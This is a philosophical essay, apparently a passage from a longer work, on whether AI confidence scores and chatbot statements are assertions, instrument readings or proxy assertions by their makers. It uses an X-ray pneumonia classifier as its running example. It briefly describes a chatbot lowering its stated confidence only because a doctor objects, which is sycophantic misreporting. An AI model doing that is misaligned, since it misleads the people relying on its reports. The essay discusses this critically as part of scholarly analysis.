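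Warnings have a larger role in an example from Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. He imagines a future assistant called Alexa 2.0, whose manual tells buyers not to expect it to get everything right immediately, because it learns from them. One day it wrongly tells a user that the sun is shining. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which can neither predict nor control what the assistant has learned to say. If such errors went on for months, Amazon would be responsible, but as the seller of a defective product. Blaming the assistant seems no better. Yet a person who tells someone something false owes that listener in particular an apology or an excuse, and here nobody seems to owe the user one. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. He concludes that people must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that chatbots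 don't really speak, and he prefers the first option.

The gap may be narrower than he thinks. A company can't foresee each sentence its chatbot will write, but it can measure how often sentences of a certain kind are false. The gap also depends on nobody being in control. That may be true of a percentage that a chatbot arrives at after months of learning from one user, but not of the altered number on the X-ray display, because the maker chose it and knew which X-rays would get it.

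### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) turn Peirce's idea that asserters are liable to penalties into a test of who can make assertions. An asserter's outputs must have a *descriptive function*, meaning that part of their purpose is to be true or informative, and those who deal with the asserter must be able to sanction it.

Models trained only to predict text lack the descriptive function, though fine-tuning for correctness may supply it. The X-ray classifier probably has it as well, and so does any thermometer. The requirement of sanction excludes more. For sanctions to be possible, Butlin and Viebahn hold, three things must be true:

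- Others keep track of how credible the asserter is.
- The asserter is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

Butlin and Viebahn apply these conditions to two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Users can track how often a chatbot is right, and developers can use people's ratings to change how it behaves. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for these chatbots, because they have no interests. To have interests, they suggest, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

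Others also think that a commitment requires something to be at stake. Schlangen (2025) said in a keynote lecture that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can have no consequences. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues from the reader's side that people want anyone who makes a public assertion to stake some reputation on it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) surveys work on whether machines can be accountable and agrees with the writers who hold that accountability can't pass to machines.

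Everyone knows which chatbot wrote "I am 87% confident", but if Butlin and Viebahn are right, it isn't open to sanction even in principle, because nothing anyone could do would be bad for it. A defender of chatbot assertion might compare it to the prank caller, but the caller escapes sanction only in practice. People can't sanction him because they don't know who he is, and they could if they found out.

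Brandom's view may leave more room for chatbots to be committed to their percentages. For him, commitment is a social status that a community creates by treating its members as having it. If doctors came to treat chatbots as committed, perhaps the chatbots would be. But the doctors would have to do more than talk this way. They would need a way to treat a chatbot that had broken a commitment differently from a faulty device, and so far they can only stop using it or report the fault.

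### The thermometer that takes complaints

Butlin and Viebahn defend the condition about losing credibility with the example of a thermometer that has a button for users to press when a reading is inaccurate. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users are keeping track of its credibility, and it is sensitive to this, yet it seems implausible that it asserts what the temperature is or that pressing the button is a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that this is because losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer.

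An X-ray tool could work in much the same way. Suppose it starts out displaying 95%, doctors send back the final diagnoses, and 870 of the 1,000 patients with that score turn out to have pneumonia. The displayed odds were 19 to 1 and the observed odds are about 6.7 to 1, so the software lowers the odds by a factor of about 2.8. In the recalibration formula with $b=1$, this means setting $a$ to about $-1.04$:

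$$\operatorname{logit}(0.95)-1.04\approx\operatorname{logit}(0.87)$$

The next patients with X-rays like these get 87%.

Unlike a thermometer that reads 39 °C when the temperature is 37 °C, a tool that gives a healthy patient 87% has not necessarily made an error. If doctors pressed the button for every healthy patient, and the tool recalibrated after 50 presses, it would recalibrate after about 385 patients scored at 87%, even if its scores were perfectly calibrated. The software must therefore also count the patients who did have pneumonia.

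That makes the feedback more sophisticated, but it doesn't give the tool anything to lose. A drop from 95% to 87% may hurt the company's sales, but it doesn't humiliate the software. So on Butlin and Viebahn's account, a score that the software recalibrates from users' feedback is no closer to being an assertion than the thermometer's reading is. The same is true of a chatbot's stated confidence if training on users' ratings has only taught the chatbot to write lower percentages.

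However, their condition may be too demanding. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still assert things, although losing credibility may not harm him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he still has interests, even if his reputation is no longer one of them. But then having interests would matter more than being open to this sanction, and they would need a separate argument for why only beings with interests can assert.

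### Proto-assertion

In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne suggest that it is too crude to say either that chatbots assert or that they don't. Chatbots have much in common with people who assert things. They can apparently state facts, ask questions, give warnings and make up stories, and users mind a falsehood much more in what looks like a statement of fact than in a story. Advanced chatbots also, though imperfectly, defend and explain what they have written, and retract it when it turns out to be unsupported. But it is doubtful whether they fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, or can be sanctioned.

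Williams and Bayne find the same mixture in small children. A toddler whose father asks what she did today may answer, "Zoo!" It isn't clear that she fully understands the word or can reason about what her father believes, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Still, she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo, and she can learn from being told that the animal in her book is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-assertor*, as one might call a child who manages a few unsteady steps a proto-walker. They think chatbots are proto-assertors too, with a different mix of abilities.

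The thermometer with the button also meets some of the conditions for sanction, which could make the category of proto-assertor trivial. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks nearly everything else. It can't defend or explain its readings or switch between different kinds of speech, and it has no real understanding and nothing much like a belief. They argue that if it were given all these things, it would be less obvious that it wasn't even a proto-assertor.

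This explains why a chatbot differs from a thermometer, but it may not persuade Butlin and Viebahn. A thermometer that could explain its readings would still have nothing to lose by being wrong. The disagreement is over whether being open to sanction is necessary for assertion or only one feature among several. The toddler example gives Williams and Bayne some support, because people are reluctant to say that she asserts nothing, even though she meets the condition about losing credibility hardly better than a chatbot does. But Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of a halfway stage. They hold that it makes little sense to call something a speech act, such as an assertion or a promise, to some degree.

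The idea of proto-assertion changes little for the X-ray classifier. Its score informs doctors, but the classifier has almost none of the other features. Even if the software marked the part of the lung that raised the score, that would be at most the beginning of an explanation. The chatbot has a much better claim to be a proto-assertor, particularly if it can explain why it wrote 87% and lowers the figure when the doctor points out an old scar. It is less clear which norms apply to a proto-assertor. If the toddler said "Zoo!" after a day at home, her father would correct her but might hesitate to call it a lie. One might also hesitate to say that a chatbot lies when it writes "95%" but its internal signals correspond to 87%.

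Marsili allows for degrees in a different way. In his talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, he argues that artificial utterances satisfy several conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees. A chatbot's sentence might come close to being an assertion if assertion mainly requires presenting something as true, but fall well short if it requires being accountable. People who disagree about whether the chatbot asserts its 87% may just have different conceptions of assertion in mind.

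### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that current models can't assert. The argument begins with Grice's view that people in a rational conversation cooperate by trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, given what the other person wants from the conversation. Almotahari says that this cooperation requires *discursive respect*, a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly.

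When two people cooperate on something and one shows the other discursive respect, the other ought to return it, or she is taking advantage. It would be wrong to ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help and then, as he begins to explain, say you were only curious and walk off. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology or explanation. If the chatbot had discursive respect for her, she would owe it some in return. Almotahari concludes that it has none, and so can't be a cooperative speaker.

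The last step connects cooperation with assertion. When an assertion succeeds as it should, the speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the listener. To assert something is to use this ability, or seem to use it. Liars have the ability and exploit it, which is why people believe them. A model that can't cooperate lacks the ability, so it can't assert anything, even falsely.

The weakest point in Almotahari's argument seems to be the inference from what users owe a chatbot to what the chatbot is like. A chatbot might be reliably disposed to give a doctor the relevant, accurate information she wants, which is roughly how Almotahari defines respect, and closing the tab might be harmless only because the chatbot can't be hurt. Almotahari would answer that a disposition that creates no obligations isn't respect, whatever behaviour it produces, and suggests that the obligation comes from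 a kind of vulnerability. Dismissive treatment can make a person feel small, and current models probably can't suffer in that way. So the argument ends up close to Butlin and Viebahn's objection that the model has nothing at stake, though the reasoning is different.

Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one particular way of passing on knowledge. Very young children don't assert in that sense, although Almotahari accepts that they do in the everyday sense. A chatbot might likewise assert in the everyday sense, and people who accuse someone of lying usually have no technical sense in mind.

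Almotahari suggests that if models don't pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, they may be more like reliable clocks. People learn the time by observing a clock, not by accepting its assurance. The comparison suits the classifier's score, which nobody was tempted to treat as an assurance. It is more surprising when applied to the chatbot's "I am 87% confident". On this view, despite the "I", a doctor would have to treat the sentence as evidence and find out from past cases how often the chatbot was right when it wrote that number.

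## The percentage as an instrument reading

If the X-ray tool is like a clock, nobody uses its score to make a claim. There are good reasons for this view. Nobody at the company has seen the patient or formed an opinion about her. The software turns her X-ray into a number by the same steps it applies to every X-ray, and the number would be the same even if every employee thought the tool was worthless. If the hospital has compared past scores with later diagnoses, the doctor doesn't have to trust anyone's honesty. Similarly, nobody thinks a thermometer's maker asserts that a patient has a fever, and some courts have refused to treat machine outputs as hearsay.

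### Natural and non-natural meaning

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two ways one thing can mean another. Spots on a child's skin mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. The spots have *natural* meaning. If they mean measles, the child has measles, so nobody can sensibly say, "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." The rings have *non-natural* meaning, so a passenger can say that they mean the bus is full but that the conductor is mistaken. The conductor also meant something by the rings, or should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

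A fuel gauge has something in common with both. If the needle is stuck, the driver can say, "That means the tank is half full, but it's actually empty", as the passenger can with the bell. But nobody put the needle there this morning to mean that the tank was half full. Grice noticed a similar difficulty with traffic lights. A change to red means that traffic is to stop, and this meaning seems to depend somehow on people's intentions, but it would be unnatural to say that the local authority meant this by the change. The same is true of thermometers and the X-ray tool. It would be odd to say that the company meant something about a particular patient by the 87% that appeared at 9.40 this morning.

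Grice's account of non-natural meaning concerns how an audience comes to believe something. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would be suspicious even if he had found the photograph by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises that the man wants to inform him. That recognition matters a great deal if the man draws the scene instead, because the man might only be doodling. Grice concludes that the drawing has non-natural meaning and the photograph doesn't. The X-ray score seems to be like the photograph. A doctor who knew the tool well could find "Pneumonia: 87%" in a log file that nobody meant her to see, and learn as much from it as she would from the screen.

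A doctor new to the tool would learn less from the file because she wouldn't know whether the number was a probability or the proportion of the lung affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the percent sign as an example of something whose meaning comes from collective arrangements. The new doctor has to assume that the maker was trying to inform her and used the sign in the usual way. A colleague with records of past patients doesn't need that assumption, so the display may work like a photograph for that colleague and like a drawing for her.

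### How a gauge can be wrong

Natural meaning can't explain what is wrong with an altered number. Suppose the maker changes every 87% score to 95% and raises the other scores too, so that different groups of patients still get different numbers. Of 1,000 patients marked 95%, 870 still have pneumonia. The new number is as good as the old one as evidence, and a doctor who kept records could learn to read "95%" as an 87% chance.

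Raising only the 87% scores to 95% would do more damage, because doctors could no longer tell these patients from the ones whose chance of pneumonia really was 95%. With 1,000 patients in each group, 1,820 of the 2,000 marked 95%, or 91%, would have pneumonia.

In the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, an instrument can be wrong without anyone making a claim. *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (Dretske 1984) defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate, through its various states, the condition of something else. A fuel gauge, for example, represents how much petrol is in the tank. Dretske separates what an instrument represents, which he calls the topic, from how it represents it, which he calls the comment. The gauge's topic is the tank, and its comment might be that the tank is half full.

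The user of an instrument often has to know from another source what a reading is about. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on Dretske's work point out that a thermometer registers the temperature of whatever it is in but doesn't indicate whether that is coffee, a living room or someone's mouth. The X-ray score has the same limitation, so if the hospital's software attaches it to the wrong patient, the score can be right for the X-ray and still mislead the doctor.

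Feser (2010) uses Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell to explain how functions make error possible. If the bell rings when nobody has pressed the button, the ringing doesn't naturally mean that someone has pressed it. People still take it to mean this because they use doorbells to find out whether someone is at the door. According to Stich, Dretske insisted that a theory of representation has to account for misrepresentation.

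On this account, 95% misrepresents the patient's chances if the function of the percentage is to indicate how likely pneumonia is. The percentage, like a doorbell, gets its function from the purposes people have for it, and doctors look at it to find out how likely the disease is. The maker might reply that the number is meant to get doctors to rely on the tool as much as they should, and that 95% does this better than 87%, but the maker's private purpose doesn't change the number's function.

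The altered number is also wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's struggle to allow for this kind of error in experience, for example if nothing really has the colours that people see. The X-ray tool raises the same difficulty. If a state simply represented whatever it reliably goes with, a "95%" that always went with an 87% chance would represent 87% and would not be wrong.

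Instruments avoid this problem because people have already settled what their numerals mean. Scaruffi's *The Nature of Consciousness* reports that Dretske distinguished symbols, such as those on a map, from signs that causally depend on what they indicate, such as the needle of a gauge. The X-ray display combines the two, since the X-ray determines which number a patient gets and convention determines what that number stands for. The maker who prints 95% misuses the symbols, even though the gauge still works.

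A score can be wrong even if nobody has asserted anything, just as a stuck fuel gauge can be wrong. Doctors who call a score wrong therefore aren't necessarily treating it as an assertion, which supports the view that the score is a reading.

### Track records and assurances

The philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker distinguish a *source of information*, from which people can work something out, from an *informant*, who tells them something. Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* (2025) gives a thermometer as an example of a mere source. People check whether it is calibrated, not whether it is honest. With an informant, they also consider whether she is sincere and in a position to know, and they can challenge what she says. The same person can be both. A doctor uses a patient as a source when she listens to his cough, and as an informant when he tells her how long he has had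 it.

Ernest Sosa thinks that learning from speakers and learning from instruments are more alike than this suggests. In a passage quoted in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), he calls knowledge of what a speaker thinks or says "a kind of instrumental knowledge". If a speaker is sincere and competent in the language, her words wouldn't easily misrepresent what she thinks, so a listener can rely on them to learn it. If her opinions are reliable too, the listener can also learn about the world from them, much as from a thermometer. Reductionists about testimony similarly hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. A good track record would be such a reason, whether the 87% came from a colleague or from the X-ray tool.

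One objection to Sosa is that people can take attitudes towards a speaker that make no sense towards an instrument. A doctor can take a colleague's word for something, and resent it if the colleague didn't mean what he said. In *Getting told and being believed*, Moran (2005) argues that telling someone something gives her a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence, because it rests on the speaker's free assurance. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* discusses Moran's example of a photographer who has a picture of a murder in a park. The photograph is evidence on its own, whereas a sketch would give a friend a reason to believe only because of what the photographer believes and intends. If he tells her what happened, he takes responsibility for what he says rather than just giving her evidence.

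Doctors don't need an assurance like this for each X-ray score. If the hospital has followed 1,000 patients marked 87%, a promise from the company that the next 87% is right would add almost nothing. A hospital that has just installed the tool may have only the company's word that the scores are calibrated for its patients. But that assurance, probably in a brochure or a contract, is about the tool rather than the patient on the screen.

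The score could be an assertion even though doctors can treat it as a reading. A hospital could also keep a record of one doctor's percentages and find that only 70% of the patients she calls 87% likely to have pneumonia actually have it. Her colleagues might then correct her figures, as they would correct for a thermometer that always reads high, but she would still be making assertions.

### Applying the distinction to AI

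Petruzella argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants. They argue with a chatbot, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get frustrated when it is evasive. The evidence is informal, drawn from introspection, everyday behaviour and the way companies design chatbots, and Petruzella accepts that some researchers and professionals consistently treat the outputs as data. Petruzella complains that people engage with what a chatbot says about subjects such as history but dismiss out of hand anything it says about having feelings.

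Statements of uncertainty are a partial exception to this pattern. They look like reports of the chatbot's own state, but researchers take them seriously as data they can study and improve. A doctor who reads "I am 87% confident that this is pneumonia" could do the same, arguing with the diagnosis as she would with a colleague's but treating the percentage like a thermometer reading. Petruzella thinks that switching between these attitudes requires a justification. The doctor seems to have one, because she can check the percentages against later diagnoses without deciding whether the chatbot has any confidence to report.

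Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, denies that current AI systems literally testify, since testimony is usually thought to require an intention to communicate, which they probably lack. Bell suggests reasoning about them *as if* they were human testifiers when they resemble human testifiers closely enough in the features that matter. In this model, an output marked as high confidence corresponds to an expert's assertion. Bell says a system that reads chest X-rays can act as an expert in some respects, so the model should apply to the X-ray tool. The model could help a hospital decide when to defer to a score of 87%, because that decision depends mostly on things like the tool's track record.

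The model is much less useful for deciding whether a confidence score of 95% is a lie. Bell lists sincerity among the features of human testifiers that have no counterpart in AI, and warns against using the model for questions where such differences matter. Reliability can't substitute for sincerity. Bell objects to one definition of an epistemic authority because it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, and a definition of assertion that required only reliability would similarly count the rings as asserting that age.

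### The thermometer and the X-ray tool compared

Bell adapts a test for analogies from the philosopher Mary Hesse, under which shared features support a conclusion only if they are what matters in the original case and no known difference undermines the conclusion. A thermometer reading seems not to be an assertion because the temperature determines it, on a fixed scale that users can check, without anyone deciding what to show. For the analogy to hold, the X-ray score would have to resemble the reading in these respects.

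The score depends causally on the patient, since her lungs affect the X-ray and the X-ray determines the number. But 87% is not the value of anything in her lungs, in the way that a thermometer reading of 39 °C is the value of her temperature. In this respect the tool is more like an old barometer with "Rain" and "Fair" painted on the dial. The needle responds to air pressure, and the words come from someone's knowledge of what weather usually follows. Similarly, the tool responds to patterns in the image, and the maker's data on earlier patients connect those patterns with a percentage.

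The percentage's scale is also less fixed than a thermometer's. A temperature of 39 °C is the same everywhere, but the right percentage varies from one hospital to another, so someone has to decide which patients the scale should fit. The barometer has a similar problem, since the label "Rain" on its dial may fit the weather in one town better than in another.

A confidence score is also harder to check than a temperature, which a nurse can take again with a different thermometer. A CT scan can't show a doctor whether the 87% was right, because one patient's outcome isn't enough to judge the figure. This is a practical drawback, but it hardly makes the score an assertion.

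The ordinary score also resembles an instrument reading on the remaining point, since nobody chooses the number for a particular patient. People do choose how to mark the scale, but a thermometer maker who wants accuracy has to put the 39 where the mercury stands at 39 °C, and a maker who recalibrates an X-ray tool has to follow the observed frequencies. The calibrated 87% therefore seems close enough to a reading, though more like a barometer's than a thermometer's.

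### Where the comparison fails

The comparison is weaker when a system scores its own answer. Suppose a fuel gauge has a light meant to show whether the gauge is working, but the same float in the tank controls both the needle and the light. If the float sticks, the needle will be wrong and the light may stay green. A chatbot that makes a diagnosis and then rates it can have a similar problem. If it mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, that mistake may produce both the wrong diagnosis and the high confidence. The rating can still be informative if high ratings usually go with correct answers, but it isn't an independent check.

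A percentage in a chatbot's sentence can also depend on things unrelated to the patient, such as the user's approval or criticism, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't rise when a nurse praises it. If a doctor objects that 87% is too high, the chatbot may write "70%" without any new information about the patient. It may also be no more accurate next time, unlike a thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints.

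An engineer could still treat the sentence as an instrument reading by recording how often the chatbot is right when it writes "87%". But people use sentences of this form to give one another assurances, so a doctor who takes it as an assurance hasn't misunderstood the English.

The comparison with an instrument reading fails more seriously when the maker chooses the number for its effect on the reader. The X-ray still determines which patients are in the group, but the maker prints 95% for them because of how doctors respond to it. If doctors came to trust the tool too much, the maker would have the same kind of reason to print 80%, even though nothing about the patients had changed.

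The maker's plan also depends on doctors taking the percentage at face value, rather than treating it purely as a reading. A doctor who relied only on the hospital's records would find that 87% of the patients marked 95% have pneumonia, and would treat them as she did before. Doctors who take the percentage at face value may think that the company is telling them something, or they may just assume that whoever set up the instrument did so honestly.

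### The rigged scale

Suppose a shopkeeper adjusts his scale so that it shows 1 kilogram when there are 900 grams of cheese on it. He weighs the cheese for a customer and lets her read the dial without saying anything. At £10 a kilogram, she pays £10 for £9 worth of cheese. The weight of the cheese determines the reading, nobody picks a figure for this customer, and the scale hasn't lied to her. But the shopkeeper has cheated her, and he couldn't defend himself by saying that he never claimed the cheese weighed a kilogram.

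If lying requires assertion and a reading isn't an assertion, a reading can't be a lie. But honesty norms can still apply to the people who set the instrument or display its output, because people can be dishonest without asserting anything, as the shopkeeper was when he adjusted the scale. The maker who prints 95% can't escape criticism for dishonesty just by showing that the display is a reading.

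Grice describes a similar case, in which someone leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect the other man. In Grice's view, the person who leaves it doesn't mean anything by it in the non-natural sense, because he doesn't intend the detective to recognise what he is trying to do. He is still trying to deceive the detective. The shopkeeper also needs his customer not to realise why the dial shows a kilogram, and the maker needs doctors not to realise why the screen shows 95%.

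Even if a reading can't itself be a lie, a person can lie by using one to assert something. If the customer asks, "Is that a kilo?", and the shopkeeper nods at the dial of his rigged scale, he has lied to her. Viebahn's doctored photograph of two acquaintances kissing is harder to classify. Like the handkerchief that deceives the detective, it deceives the friend without her having to recognise anyone's intention, because she takes it for a real photograph. By Grice's test, the sender doesn't mean anything by it, yet the participants in Viebahn's experiment rated such cases as lies. Perhaps people think someone can lie without meaning something in Grice's sense, or perhaps they don't distinguish sharply between lying and other deception when someone has faked the evidence. Either way, some people might also call the rigged scale a lie.

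The maker of the X-ray tool wants patients to get better treatment, so it may be more like a mother who secretly sets the kitchen clock ten minutes fast to help her children catch the bus. She still deceives them, though she may have a good enough reason. If she tells them, she stops deceiving them, but they will probably start subtracting the ten minutes. Likewise, if the maker told doctors how it had changed the scores, they would probably correct for the change.

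Whether someone violates the honesty norm also depends on what they know. A shop assistant who uses the rigged scale in good faith shows customers the same false weights as the shopkeeper, but he isn't dishonest. If he finds out and keeps using it without telling them, he is dishonest, even though he didn't rig it. A hospital that displays the maker's 95% is in much the same position as the assistant.

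## Whether the company makes the assertion

Even if the X-ray tool can't assert anything itself, someone might assert something through it. In 2017 Barack Obama denied, through his spokesman Kevin Lewis, that he had ever ordered surveillance of an American citizen. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, uses this example to explain how one party, the *principal*, can assert something through another, the *proxy*. People and companies do other things by proxy too, such as selling property through an estate agent or filing for bankruptcy through a law firm (Garcia-Godinez 2026, *Proxy Responsibility*). If "Pneumonia: 87%" is a proxy assertion, the principal might be the tool's maker or the hospital that shows the score to its doctors.

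### Machines as proxies

The idea that a machine could be a proxy speaker comes from Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. Nickel had in mind programs that turn data into sentences, such as one that gives doctors a morning summary of the condition of a baby in intensive care. In his view, the machine supplies the content of its output, but the force comes from the person or company that deploys it, or from nobody. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old, Lisa, whose father sends her to buy wholewheat flour. He leaves the brand and price to her because he doesn't know them, but he is the one who has to explain why they bought flour.

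Nickel requires a machine to contribute something of its own to the message. A thermometer doesn't, because its designer can say in advance what it will show at any temperature. A drive-through sign that gives each driver a message such as "You are our 412th customer" doesn't either. A route planner does when it gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, since perhaps nobody has thought about that route before. The X-ray tool falls between the sign and the route planner. Its wording is as fixed as the sign's, but nobody at the company could work out the number by looking at the X-ray.

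Nickel also thinks that machine speech can be insincere by design. Suppose a chain of coffee shops pays a navigation system's engineers to make it send drivers past the shops and call this the fastest route. The engineers know what the system is for and deliberately make it fail at that to serve another purpose. The maker who prints 95% does much the same, since doctors use the score to find out how likely pneumonia is. But the directions are insincere *speech* only if somebody is speaking through the system. Otherwise, the engineers have only rigged a device, like the shopkeeper with the scale.

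For Nickel, law and convention partly settle who is speaking. He imagines an airline whose automated system sells tickets at old prices. The airline then claims that the agreements don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. A British Columbia tribunal decided a similar case in 2024, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

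Other philosophers disagree about how sophisticated a proxy must be. Williams and Bayne report that, according to a 2024 account by Arora, even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions. If a talking thermometer qualifies, the X-ray tool seems to qualify too, although it prints its results. But this makes the account less useful for telling a claim from a reading. A nurse learns the same thing from a thermometer that reads out "39 degrees" as from one that shows it on a dial, so it would be strange if adding a loudspeaker turned every reading into the manufacturer's claim about a patient.

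Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, are stricter. They imagine Traffic I, a German municipality's system that catches speeding drivers on camera and posts them a letter demanding 50 euros. They say the letter *signals* that the driver owes the money, meaning only that it is designed to convey this information. In the same sense, a poisonous frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous, although evolution produced that signal rather than an engineer. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it doesn't represent the world to itself or have objectives of its own.

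The municipality then switches to robots called RobotCops. A RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, consults weather forecasts and accident records, asks a speeding driver for an explanation, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that it can make assertions on behalf of the police department if it stays within what the department has committed itself to. Williams and Bayne describe this as a "blanket endorsement" of whatever the system says. The robot doesn't need the complex intentions Grice required of speakers. Green and Michel think that a human tax official who writes a routine letter for the state of Missouri may not have them either, but the state still tells the taxpayer through her that he owes money.

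The X-ray classifier is much more like Traffic I than like RobotCop. But Green and Michel are asking whether the *machine* performs a speech act, and its owner might perform one even if the machine doesn't. If faulty cameras led Traffic I to send a letter to a driver who had kept to the speed limit, he would probably say that the municipality had accused him falsely, regardless of how sophisticated the software was. Similarly, the maker of the X-ray tool might use it to assert something, as people use pens, even though the tool can't be a proxy speaker.

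### Nobody knew what the tool would print

Nobody at the company knows what the tool will print for the next patient, whereas a person who writes with a pen knows what she is writing. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) proposes a separate concept of AI-testimony for outputs of this kind. The output must have propositional content and seem to the user like something a human would say, and the machine must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved. If no human is directly involved, it is hard to say who the principal is.

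This objection is strongest for a general-purpose chatbot. Williams and Bayne point out that the police department implicitly endorses its system's output, which makes it a fairly clear candidate for the principal, whereas a typical conversation with a chatbot has no clear candidate. When a chatbot writes "I am 87% confident that this is pneumonia", nobody at the company has that confidence. The word "I" makes the difficulty worse because, as Ludwig notes, listeners interpret a spokesman's words from his own position. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any official under me", he would have been talking about himself. The company could at most be asserting that its *chatbot* is 87% confident.

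The X-ray tool has a much narrower job. Its maker chose the findings it reports, the scale and the wording, so the maker could reasonably endorse its scores in advance. A principal also doesn't have to be aware of what the proxy is saying at the time. Ludwig observes that the principal may be asleep or even dead when the spokesperson speaks. But the maker doesn't know what score the tool will give next, whereas a principal who has written a statement for someone else to read knows its contents.

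Ludwig's general rule is that principals can disavow any details more specific than what they intended to convey. One example is a spokesperson who chooses her own words. In a 2015 television interview, Marie Harf of the US State Department began explaining the government's plan to defeat Islamic State by saying, "I think there's a few stages here." The government asserted through her that its plan had stages, but not that she thought so. The X-ray tool's maker intended to show a calibrated figure for each patient, but did not intend to say 87% about this one. By Ludwig's rule, it could apparently disavow that figure.

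A company that raises its scores can less plausibly say that it never claimed any particular figure than one that leaves them alone. Here, somebody at the company decided that X-rays with a calibrated estimate of 87% should show 95%. That person didn't have this patient in mind, but chose the number and intended doctors to see it. The 95% is therefore closer to a prepared statement than the unaltered 87% was.

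Whether the maker later learns of an output may also matter. Ludwig suggests that principals often count as endorsing what a spokesperson has said if they clearly know about it, could disavow it and don't. If the maker receives a log of every score and does nothing about the ones it knows to be wrong, it could likewise count as endorsing them.

### Conduits and spokespeople

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, but they distinguish, according to Williams and Bayne, two arrangements that might be called proxy assertion. When someone reads out another person's script, the assertion belongs to that other person, the principal. A spokesperson who is free to interpret the principal's views makes her own assertions about what the principal believes. She therefore has to meet the ordinary requirements for asserting, which in Butlin and Viebahn's view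 include being open to sanction.

The X-ray tool fits neither role well. It can't be a spokesperson, because it doesn't understand what the company believes and has nothing to lose by misrepresenting those beliefs. A conduit would carry a message from the company about the patient, but the company has no such message because it doesn't know she exists.

Perhaps a company can send a message by choosing a rule instead of a sentence. Green and Michel quote Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why, if an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement is an assertion, the same announcement by a computer isn't. Green and Michel reply that this assumes a computer can do what the employee does. But the example is better evidence about the airport than about the computer. Suppose the computer announces the wrong gate, and passengers miss their flight. They would say that the airport had told them the wrong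 gate, although no employee had chosen the words. The airport had arranged for the computer's announcements to count as its own.

Ludwig's conditions for this arrangement are that the principal authorises the proxy, and that the audience knows this and accepts the proxy as a way for the principal to communicate. An airport meets both conditions, because it installs the loudspeakers to tell passengers where to go and the passengers know that. The company that makes the X-ray tool has certainly authorised it to print scores. It is less clear that the company has authorised the tool to communicate the company's own claims about patients, or that doctors take the scores as the company's word. Doctors may see the scores as results from their own hospital's equipment.

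In that case the hospital may be a better candidate for the one making the assertion. If it has tested the tool on its own patients and told its doctors to use the scores, it has done more than the maker to vouch for the 87%, and it knows more about whether the figure is accurate for those patients. If the maker then secretly raised the figure to 95%, the hospital would be asserting a falsehood in good faith, and the maker would have caused this without itself asserting anything to the doctors.

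Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can give someone a reason to believe something only when one or more people accept responsibility for it. They start from Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, and they hold that machines can't be responsible. Their conclusion seems too strong. A hospital's own records can give a doctor a reason to rely on the score even if the maker has gone out of business, although she has to trust whoever kept the records.

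Sparrow and Flenady also warn against making people answer for claims they never asserted, which could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose the software automatically copies "Pneumonia: 87%" into a report that a radiologist signs. If she has read the score and left it in, a colleague can fairly treat it as part of what she is saying. But it would be unfair to hold her to a score the software added after she signed, even though the page would look the same.

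If the principal is a company, it may be sincere even when none of its employees believes what it asserts. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet in the library on Fridays only if the library is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. Each condition wins two votes out of three, so the club announces that all three are met, though no single member thinks so. In Ludwig's view, the announcement is still sincere if the members are jointly committed to acting on it. The same test would suit the X-ray tool's maker, whose employees may have different opinions about the right figure or none at all. If the company prints 95% but uses 87% to estimate how many wrong diagnoses it may have to pay for, any assertion it makes with the 95% is insincere.

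### Claiming each score and claiming that the scores are reliable

A company can also say once, in a brochure or a contract, that its scores are reliable. The people who write this claim know what they are claiming and don't need to have seen a particular patient to make it, so Freiman's objection doesn't apply.

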